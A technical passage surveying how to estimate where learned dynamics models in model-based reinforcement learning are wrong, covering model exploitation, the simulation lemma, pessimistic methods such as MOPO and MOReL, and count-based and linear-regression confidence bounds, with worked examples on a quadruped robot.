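# Estimating where a learned dynamics model is wrong, from limited data

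## Learned dynamics models and what an error estimate must say

A dynamics model is a function that predicts what a system will do next from its current state and whatever someone does to it. Engineers can write such a function down from physics or fit one, usually a neural network, to recordings of the system. The fitted kind is called a learned dynamics model, a learned simulator or a world model. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, "world model" often has a narrower meaning. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a learned transition function plus a predictor of rewards.

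A learned dynamics model is useful because a program can make its trials inside the model, where a fall does no damage. But the model is accurate in some situations and badly wrong in others, and its predictions look much the same in both. An error estimate is a number, computed from data for a particular situation and action, that should bound or at least track the model's error there.

### A walking robot

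Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, trained a dynamics model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Forty-five numbers describe the robot at any moment: the velocity and turning rate of its body, the direction of gravity as seen from the body, and the angle, speed and torque of each of its twelve joints. These numbers are the *state*, $s$. The *action*, $a$, is a set of twelve target angles, one per joint, which the controller sends 50 times a second. A state, an action and the state that followed make up one *transition*, and the network's job is to predict the last part from the first two. (Strictly, the network reads the last 32 steps, because one snapshot leaves out things that matter. One can count the whole stretch of history as the state.)

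A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each state. At every step the robot earns a reward $r_t$, which is high when it moves at the commanded speed and lower when it tilts or bumps a knee. The policy's *return* is the discounted sum of these rewards,

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t ,$$

and the expected return from a given state is that state's *value*. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99 here, so a reward 100 steps away, which is two seconds of walking, counts for $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$ of an immediate one.

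The policy then trains in imagination. The network predicts the next state, the policy picks an action for it, and this repeats for 100 steps in 4,096 imagined robots at once. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its return. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) reports that state-of-the-art methods train this way and that the policy updates never query the real environment.

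### How a policy comes to exploit the model

The algorithm maximizes the imagined return, which is the true return plus the model's error. A policy can raise the imagined return by walking better or by moving into states where the model's errors inflate it, and the two look the same inside the model. This can happen even when the errors are not optimistic on average. If a hundred policies are equally good and the model misjudges each by a random amount, the policy with the highest imagined return is the one with the most positive error.

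The standard name for this is *model exploitation*, which *RENEW* (2026) defines as a policy discovering transitions that the model misestimates and using them to reach high returns that do not transfer to the true environment. Li and colleagues found that predicted rewards for the walking robot exceeded the true ones early in training. When the policy and the model learned together online, small model errors led to overconfident behaviour and an average of more than 20 collisions. The robots were simulated, and the team gave the collisions as a reason for not trying this kind of training on hardware.

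Exploitation is worse in some settings than in others. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), a method that plans a short way ahead and replans at every step, predicted and actual returns differed little on a two-link pendulum swing-up task. That is one easy task, and the short horizon probably explains much of the small difference. A low average error also does not rule out exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that a model can predict accurately and still rate a worse policy above a better one.

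### Why the training data come from the wrong places

Somebody's policy produced the recordings, and the policy that training produces will behave differently, so it will visit different states. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put a number on this mismatch. Let $\nu(s,a)$ be the share of the training data at each state and action, and $D_\pi(s,a)$ the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends there. Their mismatch factor is the largest ratio between the two:

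$$c^{\pi}=\sup_{s,a}\frac{D_\pi(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)} .$$

Suppose a model is perfect except in one region, where the L1 distance between its predicted distribution and the true one is 2, the maximum possible. If 0.1% of the training data lie in that region, the average training error is 0.002 and the model looks very accurate. But under a policy that spends half its time there, the model's average error is 1, so the mismatch factor is 500.

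Ross and Bagnell work with costs instead of rewards, so a lower total cost $J$ is better. For a policy $\hat\pi$ trained in the model and any rival $\pi'$, they prove

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi')+\epsilon_{\text{oc}}+\tfrac12\left(c^{\hat\pi}+c^{\pi'}\right)H\,\epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the average L1 error on the training distribution, $\epsilon_{\text{oc}}$ is how far $\hat\pi$ falls short of $\pi'$ inside the model, and $H$ is a constant set by the discount factor and the range of costs. They also construct cases in which the two sides are equal, so a cleverer proof would not remove the mismatch factors.

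The factor $c^{\pi'}$ is unavoidable, since no method can be expected to match a policy that visits regions the data do not cover. The factor $c^{\hat\pi}$ is more troublesome because it depends on a policy that does not yet exist when the data are collected, and its worst case is likely. Where data are thin, the model may badly underestimate the cost, and a policy that minimises predicted cost will then steer the system into that region.

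Their remedy is to collect more data in rounds, with half the new transitions in each round coming from the exploration distribution and half from running the current policy on the real system. This removes $c^{\hat\pi}$ from the guarantee. They tested the method on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and 4 controls. On the hovering task, training on a fixed distribution succeeded with only one of three ways of gathering the data, while the iterative method succeeded with all three.

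That remedy is unavailable in offline reinforcement learning, where the model must be learned from a fixed set of recordings. For *Offline Robotic World Model*, a follow-up on the same quadruped, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) collected about an hour of walking on the real machine, or 180,000 transitions. An expert policy produced all of them, and the robot never fell. Falling therefore lies outside the *data support*, the states and actions in the recordings, and whatever the model predicts about a stumble is extrapolation.

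How badly a learned model extrapolates in practice has to be measured, and the worst case can mislead. Janner (2020), in *Model-based reinforcement learning*, reports that models trained on one policy's data predicted the states of later policies well enough to be useful, and that more data improved predictions on both the training distribution and nearby ones. This finding concerns single-step predictions.

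### One step and many steps

*One-step error* is the model's error when it starts from a true state. In a *rollout* the model reads its own previous output, so each prediction inherits the mistakes of the one before. The number of steps is the *horizon*. A rough picture: every step adds a fresh error $\delta$ and multiplies the inherited error by a factor $g$. After $h$ steps the total is

$$\delta\,(1+g+g^2+\dots+g^{h-1}).$$

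Over the robot's 100 imagined steps, the total is $100\,\delta$ with $g=1$, levels off near $10\,\delta$ with $g=0.9$, and passes $2{,}600\,\delta$ with $g=1.05$. The same one-step error can therefore be harmless or ruinous, depending on whether the model damps or amplifies small deviations. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, found models of this quadruped that were more accurate one step ahead but much less accurate over a long rollout. Most error estimates cover only a single state and action, but a policy trained in imagination is affected by the error that accumulates over the whole rollout.

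### What a single observation can reveal

Even one step ahead, a prediction can differ from the outcome for more than one reason. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness that remains however much data one collects, such as whether the robot steps on a loose stone. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of data and shrinks as data arrive. Li and colleagues try to measure both on the quadruped. They estimate aleatoric uncertainty from a variance that the network predicts for its own output, and epistemic uncertainty from the spread between five sets of predictions. A third cause is *misspecification*, where no model in the chosen class equals the true dynamics. A linear model of a leg that strikes the ground will still be wrong after a billion transitions, even though the uncertainty in its coefficients will have shrunk to almost zero.

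An error estimate has to isolate the model's error from the noise, and a short calculation shows why this is hard. Take one coordinate of the next state and write it as $y=f(s,a)+\varepsilon$, where $f$ is the true average outcome and the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\hat f$ be the model's prediction, and let $y$ be a fresh observation that played no part in fitting it. The residual is $y-\hat f=(f-\hat f)+\varepsilon$. Squaring it and taking the expectation gives

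$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f)^2\big]=(f-\hat f)^2+2(f-\hat f)\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]+\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2]=(f-\hat f)^2+\sigma^2 .$$

The middle term vanishes because the noise averages to zero, so the expected squared residual is the squared model error plus the noise variance. We can observe only the sum. If the model's prediction of a joint speed differs from the observed value by 0.3, we can't tell from that one observation whether the model was perfect and the noise contributed 0.3, the model was off by 0.3 and there was no noise, or the model was off by 1.0 and the noise happened to cancel most of the error.

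Repeated observations at exactly the same state and action would separate the model's error from noise. With $n$ of them, the average residual approaches $f-\hat f$, with a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$, and the scatter around that average gives an estimate of $\sigma$. But a robot with 45 continuous state variables never returns to exactly the same state. Any estimate of error at a point must therefore use observations from other points and assume something about how those points relate to this one. I don't know of a way around this, and methods differ mostly in which assumption they make.

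Comparing two models is easier than judging one, because the noise variance adds equally to both average squared residuals when they are computed on the same held-out transitions. The difference between the averages therefore estimates the difference in squared model error, whatever the noise. Ross and Bagnell face the same difficulty in judging a single model. The L1 error in their bound cannot be computed from samples, because each transition is only one draw from the true distribution, so they instead fit the model by maximising the likelihood of the data.

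### One constant or an estimate that varies

The crudest response to unknown error is a single worst-case constant. Suppose the predicted forward speed is never off by more than 1 metre per second. That may be a fair description of stumbles and absurdly cautious for steady trotting, where the error might be 0.01. The constant is also useless for steering a policy. Subtract a fixed penalty $\kappa$ from every reward and every policy's return drops by $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\,\kappa$ for the robot. The order of the policies stays as it was, and training picks the same exploitative one. (If a fall ends the run, things get worse, because a fallen robot stops paying the penalty.)

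A *data-dependent* estimate is small where data are plentiful and large where they are scarce, so subtracting it does change the order. This approach, known as *pessimism*, makes poorly known regions unattractive. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes a line of offline methods as based on the principle that policy learning should account for epistemic error and not treat all predictions as equally reliable.

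### Ranking, scale and interval coverage

An error estimate can do well on one of three measures and badly on another. *Ranking* is whether the estimate orders predictions correctly from better to worse. *Scale* is whether it gets the size of the error right. *Interval coverage* is the share of true outcomes that fall within the predicted interval, here the prediction plus or minus the estimate. If the errors are Gaussian and the estimate is their standard deviation, coverage should be 68%, the benchmark Singh uses. The table gives three estimates for the same five invented predictions, without noise.

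| Prediction | Actual error | Estimate A | Estimate B | Estimate C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Rank correlation with error | | +1.0 | −0.9 | +1.0 |
| Interval coverage | | 0% | 60% | 60% |

Estimate A ranks the five predictions perfectly but is ten times too small, so no outcome falls inside its interval. Estimate B has exactly the right average size, and its interval coverage is as close to 68% as five points allow. It is still the most dangerous of the three because it is smallest where the model is worst, so a policy that avoids high estimates would favor prediction 5. Estimate C does well on both order and size.

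Multiplying by ten corrects A completely, but no positive factor corrects B. This is why some people care mainly about ranking. A method that subtracts the estimate from the reward first multiplies it by a weight, which can correct a constant error of scale. Singh adds that the weight cannot correct a scale error that grows along the rollout. Someone also has to choose the weight. When Li and colleagues tried several on the quadruped, policies trained with weights of 0.5 or less scored well in imagined rollouts but failed on the true dynamics, often unable to walk at all. With weights of 2.0 or more, the robot mostly stood still. A weight of 1.0 worked, but finding that out required runs on the true dynamics, which a purely offline learner does not have. A guarantee about a policy's return needs the scale to be right from the start.

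Researchers deal with errors in learned dynamics models in four main ways. They bound the error using assumptions about the system, estimate it from how much several models' predictions differ, calibrate error estimates against held-out data, or train policies in ways that avoid estimating the error at every state. They disagree about how much data an estimate needs, whether the estimates match the real error, and whether better estimates lead to better policies.

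## From model error to a bound on a policy's return

The *simulation lemma* connects a model's one-step error to a policy's return. Kearns and Singh proved the original form in 2002, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, for systems with a finite number $N$ of states. They showed that every policy's return in the model is within $\epsilon$ of its real return if every transition probability in the model is within $O((\epsilon/NTG)^2)$ of the true one, where $T$ is the number of steps that matter and $G$ is the largest return possible in that time. This bound doesn't apply to a robot with 45 continuous state variables, because $N$ is infinite. Later versions don't depend on $N$, and the one below takes only a few lines to prove.

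### Deriving the simulation lemma

Let $P(\cdot|s,a)$ be the true distribution of the next state and $\hat P(\cdot|s,a)$ the model's. Assume that the rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1. Write $J(\pi)$ for the policy's expected return in reality, $\hat J(\pi)$ for its expected return in the model, and $V^\pi(s)$ for its value from state $s$ in reality. The proof comes from *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), which adapted it from earlier work. It works by running the policy partly in the model and partly in the real system.

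Let $W_j$ be the expected return when the model produces the first $j$ transitions and the real system produces all the others. Then $W_0=J(\pi)$. As $j$ grows, $W_j$ approaches $\hat J(\pi)$, because everything after step $j$ is worth at most $\gamma^j/(1-\gamma)$. The gap is therefore a sum of small changes:

$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\,(W_{j+1}-W_j).$$

Now compare $W_j$ with $W_{j+1}$. In both, the model produces the first $j$ transitions, so the policy arrives at the same distribution of $(s_j,a_j)$ with the same rewards behind it. The only difference is where $s_{j+1}$ comes from: the real system for $W_j$, the model for $W_{j+1}$. After that both continue in the real system, where the rest of the run is worth $V^\pi(s_{j+1})$, discounted by $\gamma^{j+1}$. So

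$$W_{j+1}-W_j=\gamma^{j+1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[G(s_j,a_j)\big],\qquad G(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}[V^\pi(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}[V^\pi(s')].$$

$G$ is the one-step error in predicted value, positive where the model makes the next state look better than it is. The weights $\gamma^j$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Dividing by that total turns the sum into an average over $\hat d^\pi$, the discounted share of time that the policy spends at each state and action *in the model*:

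$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\hat d^{\pi}}\big[G(s,a)\big].$$

This is still an equality. Errors matter only where the policy goes in the model, and only if they change the value of the next state. For example, if the reward depends only on speed, misplacing the robot by a metre on a flat floor doesn't change the value. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models*, similarly argue against the view that a model must be accurate everywhere to yield a good policy. They trace this point to the first bound of this kind, by Whitt in 1978.

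*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, a 2026 paper on training simulators, uses another version of the lemma, which averages over the states that the policy visits in reality and takes the value function from the model. An offline learner can't use that version directly for a new policy because it can't collect the real visits. The version derived here averages over states from model rollouts, which the learner can generate, but it depends on the real value function $V^\pi$, which is unknown.

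### The accuracy that the lemma demands

Since $V^\pi$ is unknown, the usual move is to assume the worst about it. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. If it equals $D$, the two expectations of any function differ by at most $D$ times the function's range. Values here lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $|G|\le D/(1-\gamma)$, and

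$$\big|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\le\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the total variation error averaged over $\hat d^\pi$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ enters once because the model can err at every step, and again because each error can spoil all the reward that follows.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Largest return | Multiplier $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ | Gap allowed by $\epsilon=0.01$ | $\epsilon$ needed for a gap of 5% of the largest return |
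|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 90 | 0.9 | 0.0056 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9,900 | 99 | 0.0005 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 9,990 | 0.00005 |

At the walking robot's discount factor of 0.99, an average error of 0.01 allows a gap of 99, which guarantees almost nothing because returns can only lie between 0 and 100. To keep the gap within 5, the model can misplace only about one two-thousandth of the probability per step.

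A small average error can produce a large gap in return, so the bound is not large merely because the proof is loose. Suppose the real robot is certain to fall on its first step and never earns anything again, while the model predicts that it stays up and earns 1 at every later step. The model is perfect everywhere else. The first step has a weight of $1-\gamma=0.01$ in the average and an error of 1, so $\epsilon=0.01$, and the gap is $0.99+0.99^2+\dots=99$.

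A stronger assumption does help. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, suppose that the error is at most $\epsilon$ at *every* state. They follow the probability on which model and reality still agree. At least a share $1-\epsilon$ of it survives each step, so at least $(1-\epsilon)^t$ is left after $t$ steps, and the gap is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)} .$$

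With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, this comes to 49.7, about half the earlier figure. Lobel and Parr construct a two-state example that reaches the bound exactly. One system stays in a good state forever, while the other moves from it to a worthless state with probability $\epsilon$ per step. But the two bounds are nearly equal for small errors, and keeping the gap to 5 still requires an error of about 0.0005.

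Knowing how much state values vary can loosen the requirement substantially. If the best and worst states differ in value by 10 instead of 100, an average error of 0.01 allows a gap of up to 9.9. The difference in value may be that small during steady trotting, but not when a fall is possible.

Total variation also penalizes small errors heavily in systems with little noise. If the model and the system are both deterministic, a knee angle that is wrong by a hundredth of a degree gives a total variation error of 1, the maximum. As an alternative, Yu and colleagues assume that $V^\pi$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states, so in the deterministic case $|G|$ is at most $L$ times the distance between the predicted and the true next state. They consider this assumption generally impossible to verify in their setting. Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based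 Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that it usually holds, because at the edge of stability a nudge to a robot's leg decides whether the robot falls, and the value drops sharply across that edge.

Averaging over the new policy's visits also brings back the mismatch with the recorded data. A bound can account for this by adding a term for how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data. Fan and Ramadge quote such a bound from Janner and colleagues (2019), but it is very loose. With rewards between −1 and 1, returns span 200 points. If the two policies' action distributions differ by at most 0.01 in total variation, the bound allows a gap of 400 between the predicted and true returns, even when the model is perfect on the data.

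Lobel and Parr show that the policy trained to be best in the model falls short of the best policy in the real environment by at most the sum of two gaps, one for each policy. As in Ross and Bagnell's bound, the trained policy's gap is the troublesome one.

### Subtracting the error from the reward

Pessimism removes the trained policy's gap from the guarantee. Suppose an error estimate $u(s,a)$ satisfies

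$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\hat P(\cdot|s,a),P(\cdot|s,a)\big)\le u(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a .$$

Yu and colleagues call such an estimate *admissible*. They replace the reward by $\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$, with $\lambda=\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ for rewards between 0 and 1, and train the policy in the model on $\tilde r$. Write $\tilde J(\pi)$ for the penalised return. The return in the model is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$ times the average reward over $\hat d^\pi$, so the lemma gives

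$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat d^\pi}\big[r-\gamma G\big]\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat d^\pi}\big[r-\lambda u\big]=\tilde J(\pi).$$

The penalised return is thus a lower bound on the real return, for every policy at once. A policy can no longer look good in the model merely because the model is wrong about it. (Yu and colleagues state their constant for rewards between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$. With total variation as defined here, that range needs twice the $\lambda$ they give. For rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$ their constant is right.)

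Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest penalised return, $\pi$ any rival, and $\bar u(\pi)$ the average of $u$ over the rival's visits in the model. Then

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\tilde J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\tilde J(\pi)\;=\;\hat J(\pi)-\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar u(\pi)\;\ge\;J(\pi)-\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar u(\pi).$$

The steps use, in order, the lower bound just proved, the choice of $\hat\pi$, the definition of the penalty, and the simulation lemma for $\pi$. The result is MOPO's main theorem, written with a normalised average. The only error left in the bound is the error along the path of $\pi$, not $\hat\pi$.

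The natural policy to compare against is the one that collected the data. The model was trained on that policy's transitions, so Yu and colleagues expect $\bar u$ to be small for it, though the theorem doesn't prove this. At $\gamma=0.99$ the multiplier on $\bar u$ is 19,800. If $\bar u=0.0001$ for the expert that walked the quadruped for an hour, the trained policy is at most 2 points worse than the expert, but if $\bar u=0.001$, it may be 20 points worse. The same holds for any other policy that stays near the data, including one better than the expert. For a policy that is often far from the data, the subtracted term exceeds 100 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

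The penalty does not force $\hat\pi$ to imitate the data. With $\lambda=99$, a step at $u=0.02$ incurs a penalty of 1.98, which is larger than any single reward, but later rewards can make up for it. A shortcut through ten such steps at the start of a run reduces the penalized return by about 19 points, and training will favor the shortcut if it gains more than that afterwards.

### Ending the run at unknown states

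*MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran et al., 2020) replaces the graded penalty with a yes-or-no decision. A state-action pair is *known* if the model's total variation error there is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$. Every other pair is *unknown*, even if the model is accurate there. In the altered model, an unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the policy can never leave and where the reward is the lowest possible at every step.

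This construction predates offline learning. Kearns and Singh redirected all transitions out of the known states to an absorbing state with zero reward, which cannot raise a policy's return when rewards are non-negative. They used it for exploration. If no policy could achieve a near-optimal return within the known states, some policy had to have a fair chance of quickly reaching an unknown one, and their algorithm would run that policy to collect more data. An offline learner cannot collect more data, so it only tries to avoid HALT.

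Kidambi and colleagues let rewards run from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$. Shifted and scaled to run from 0 to 1, and without a small term for misjudged starting states, their theorem is

$$J(\pi)-\frac{\gamma\,\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T}]}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;\hat J_{\mathrm{HALT}}(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi)+\frac{\gamma\,\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $T$ is the first step at which $\pi$ reaches an unknown pair in the *real* system, or infinity if it never does. The right-hand inequality makes the altered model's return a lower bound on the real one, up to the error that remains on known pairs. The left-hand inequality limits how pessimistic the altered model can be, because stopping at step $T$ loses at most the reward from then on, which is worth no more than $\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$.

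It follows that the trained policy falls short of the best policy by at most

$$\epsilon_{\text{opt}}+\frac{2\gamma\,\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T^*}]}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is what the training algorithm leaves on the table in the altered model and $T^*$ is the best policy's $T$. Suppose the best way to walk the quadruped always meets its first unknown pair after two seconds, or 100 steps. The last term is then $100\times0.99^{100}\approx37$ points. If that happens only after ten seconds, it is 0.7. If one run in a hundred meets an unknown pair immediately and the others never do, it is 1. The middle term is as demanding as ever, since $\alpha=0.0005$ alone costs 9.9 points.

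Counting time to the first unknown pair can give a much tighter bound than counting visits. A policy that enters the unknown region after ten seconds and stays there spends 0.66% of its discounted time in it. Kidambi and colleagues also give a bound based on that share, which would allow a loss of 66 points, while the bound based on $T^*$ allows 0.7.

Without data on what good policies do, no offline method can avoid this loss in general. Kidambi and colleagues construct problems in which the best policy spends a small share of its time on pairs missing from the data, and every method that learns only from those data loses an amount proportional to that share. They describe this limit as matching their guarantee up to a logarithmic factor. With the constants included, the two still differ by a factor of about 37 at $\gamma=0.99$, so there may be room for improvement.

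The two methods differ most when a policy briefly leaves the region the data covers. HALT ends the run at the first unknown pair. Yu and colleagues point out that MOPO's graded penalty allows a policy to take a few risky actions and then return to that region.

### When the estimate does not bound the error

Both theorems assume a bound on the model's error, which is the hard part to obtain. MOPO requires $u$ to be at least as large as the true error at every state and action, and MOReL requires the error to be at most $\alpha$ at every state-action pair it classifies as known. An estimate that ranks predictions perfectly but is ten times too small satisfies neither condition.

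To see what an underestimate does, let $e(s,a)$ be the amount by which $u$ falls short of the true error, and zero where it doesn't. Going through the four steps of MOPO's proof again gives

$$J(\hat\pi)\ge J(\pi)-\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[\,2\bar u(\pi)+\bar e(\pi)+\bar e(\hat\pi)\Big],$$

with bars for averages over each policy's visits in the model. The last term brings the trained policy's own path back into the guarantee. Training looks for high predicted rewards with low penalties, and a region where $u$ is low by mistake offers exactly that. If $\hat\pi$ spends 1% of its time where $u$ is 0 and the true error is 1, the term is 99 points. An estimate can therefore be valid almost everywhere and still give no protection. MOReL has the same weakness: an unknown pair wrongly labelled as known never leads to HALT, and the policy is free to exploit whatever the model predicts there.

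If $u$ overestimates the model's error, the theorems still hold but may be of no use. Setting $u=1$ everywhere is always admissible, because total variation never exceeds 1, but the resulting constant penalty doesn't change the order of the policies. Under MOReL, labelling every pair unknown sends every policy to HALT on its first step, so they all tie. More often, an overestimate is large in some places and small in others, and it drives the policy away from good states that the model predicts well. If $u$ is ten times too large, the bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of a rival with a true average error of 0.0005 rises from 9.9 points to 99, which is too loose to be a useful guarantee against that rival.

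In practice, both teams estimated the error from several trained models, with no proof that the estimates bound it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and let the user choose $\lambda$, larger if $u$ is too small and smaller if it is too large. The 2026 application paper *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* reports that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance when the data contain it, although in theory it should only improve on the policy behind the data. This happened in Yu and colleagues' own tests with a simulated hopping robot, where MOPO scored 23.7 and plain imitation of the data scored 111.9. The cause can't be determined from these scores. The estimate may have been too small somewhere or too large along the expert's path, or training may not have found the policy with the highest penalised return.

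## Bounds from counting and linear regression

MOPO and MOReL assume an error estimate that never falls below the true error. Such estimates provably exist for systems with finitely many states and for systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and action. Each bound holds with a stated probability and shrinks wherever data accumulate. If the assumptions are true, the bound can be used without first checking it against real errors.

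### Counting visits

Suppose a system has $S$ states and someone has tried one action in one state $n$ times. The obvious model is the table of observed frequencies, $\hat P$. We assume that the $n$ outcomes are independent draws from the true distribution $P$.

The L1 distance between $\hat P$ and $P$ is twice the largest amount by which $\hat P$ overstates the probability of any set of next states. For one fixed set, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, says that the chance of overstating by $\epsilon/2$ or more is at most $e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}$. There are $2^S-2$ sets to worry about, leaving out the empty set and the full one, where the frequencies can't be wrong. Adding up the chances gives

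$$\Pr\big(\|\hat P-P\|_1\ge\epsilon\big)\le(2^S-2)\,e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}.$$

This is the simplest form of a bound that Weissman and colleagues published in 2003. To be wrong with probability at most $\delta$, one needs

$$n=\frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\Big[\ln(2^S-2)+\ln\frac1\delta\Big].$$

For 100 states, 95% confidence and an L1 error of 0.001, the bound gives $2{,}000{,}000\times(69.3+3.0)$, or about 145 million samples for a single state-action pair. (This L1 error equals a total variation error of 0.0005, the error needed for a 5% gap in return at $\gamma=0.99$ under the simulation lemma.) At 50 transitions a second, the quadruped would have to repeat the same action in the same state for 33 days. With four actions there are 400 pairs, and making all 400 bounds hold at once takes about 63 billion samples in total.

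| States | Samples per pair for L1 error 0.1 | For 0.01 | For 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 200,000 | 20 million |
| 100 | 14,500 | 1.4 million | 145 million |
| 1,000 | 139,000 | 14 million | 1.4 billion |

Confidence is cheap by comparison. Going from 95% to 99.9% adds only 8 million samples to the 145 million.

Most of these samples would still be needed with a tighter proof. If all 100 next states are equally likely, the average L1 error after $n$ trials is about $7.9/\sqrt n$, so it takes 63 million trials to bring even the *average* error down to 0.001. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) derives tighter inequalities, but in the worst case every estimator needs a number of samples that grows like $S/\epsilon^2$. Knowing more about the system helps much more. If we know which three next states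 are possible, 9.6 million samples are enough.

Solved for the error instead of for $n$, the formula gives an estimate of the kind MOPO needs, in total variation:

$$u(s,a)=\frac12\sqrt{\frac{2}{n(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{2^S-2}{\delta}} .$$

With 100 states, $u$ is 0.019 for a pair visited 100,000 times and 0.19 for one visited 1,000 times. For a pair visited 36 times or fewer, $u$ exceeds the maximum possible error of 1, so the bound is uninformative.

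### Known pairs, unknown pairs and plausible systems

Researchers first used such counts for exploration. In E3, the algorithm of Kearns and Singh, a state becomes known once the learner has tried every action there often enough. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the accuracy, and E3 requires an accuracy of order $(\epsilon/NTG)^2$, so the count grows like $(NTG/\epsilon)^4$. For $N=100$ states, $T=100$ steps, a largest return of $G=100$ and a tolerance of $\epsilon=5$, the count is $1.6\times10^{21}$ before any constants. Kearns and Singh wanted to prove that the count is polynomial, and they did, but it is too large to use as a setting.

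R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced in 2002, simplifies the rule. *Provably Efficient Learning with Typed Parametric Models*, by Brunskill, Leffler and colleagues, builds on R-max and describes it as follows. Every state-action pair starts as unknown. In the learner's model, an unknown pair leads back to the same state and has the highest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$. The learner always follows the best policy in this model, so it heads for unknown pairs whenever the model predicts a higher return from doing so. After a preset number of visits, the pair becomes known and the model uses the observed frequencies instead. Because each pair stays unknown for only a limited number of visits, the learner behaves near-optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps, with high probability. MOReL's HALT state works in a similar way but gives unknown pairs a low value, so the learner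 avoids them.

UCRL2 dispenses with the threshold. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this algorithm, which belongs to a family that *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes. The learner draws a confidence region around the observed frequencies of every pair, wide for a pair with ten visits and narrow for one with ten thousand. All systems that fit inside these regions are plausible, and the learner follows the best policy of the most favourable one. (A pessimistic learner could take the least favourable one instead.)

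For UCRL2, Jaksch and colleagues bound the reward lost over $T$ steps, compared with the best policy, by roughly $DS\sqrt{AT}$. Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of actions, and the diameter $D$ is the average number of steps the fastest route takes between the two states that are hardest to connect. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a loss below the order of $\sqrt{DSAT}$. With 100 states and a diameter of 25, these two expressions differ by a factor of 50.

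*Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2019) closes that gap up to logarithmic factors with intervals that depend on the observed variance. Intervals that ignore variance are wider than necessary for rare events, whose probabilities can be estimated with less absolute error. After 10,000 trials, the observed frequency of a fall with probability 0.001 has a standard error of 0.0003, compared with 0.005 for heads on a fair coin.

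### Confidence ellipsoids for linear systems

A table of counts learns nothing about one state from visits to another. A linear model uses every observation everywhere. Stack the state and action into one vector $z$ and write one coordinate of the next state as $y=\theta_*^\top z+\eta$, where $\theta_*$ is unknown and the noise $\eta$ has mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $t$ transitions, regularised least squares gives

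$$\hat\theta=V^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t} z_i y_i,\qquad V=\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^{t} z_i z_i^\top .$$

The data matrix $V$ is large in directions that the data explore often and small in neglected ones. The constant $\lambda$ keeps it invertible.

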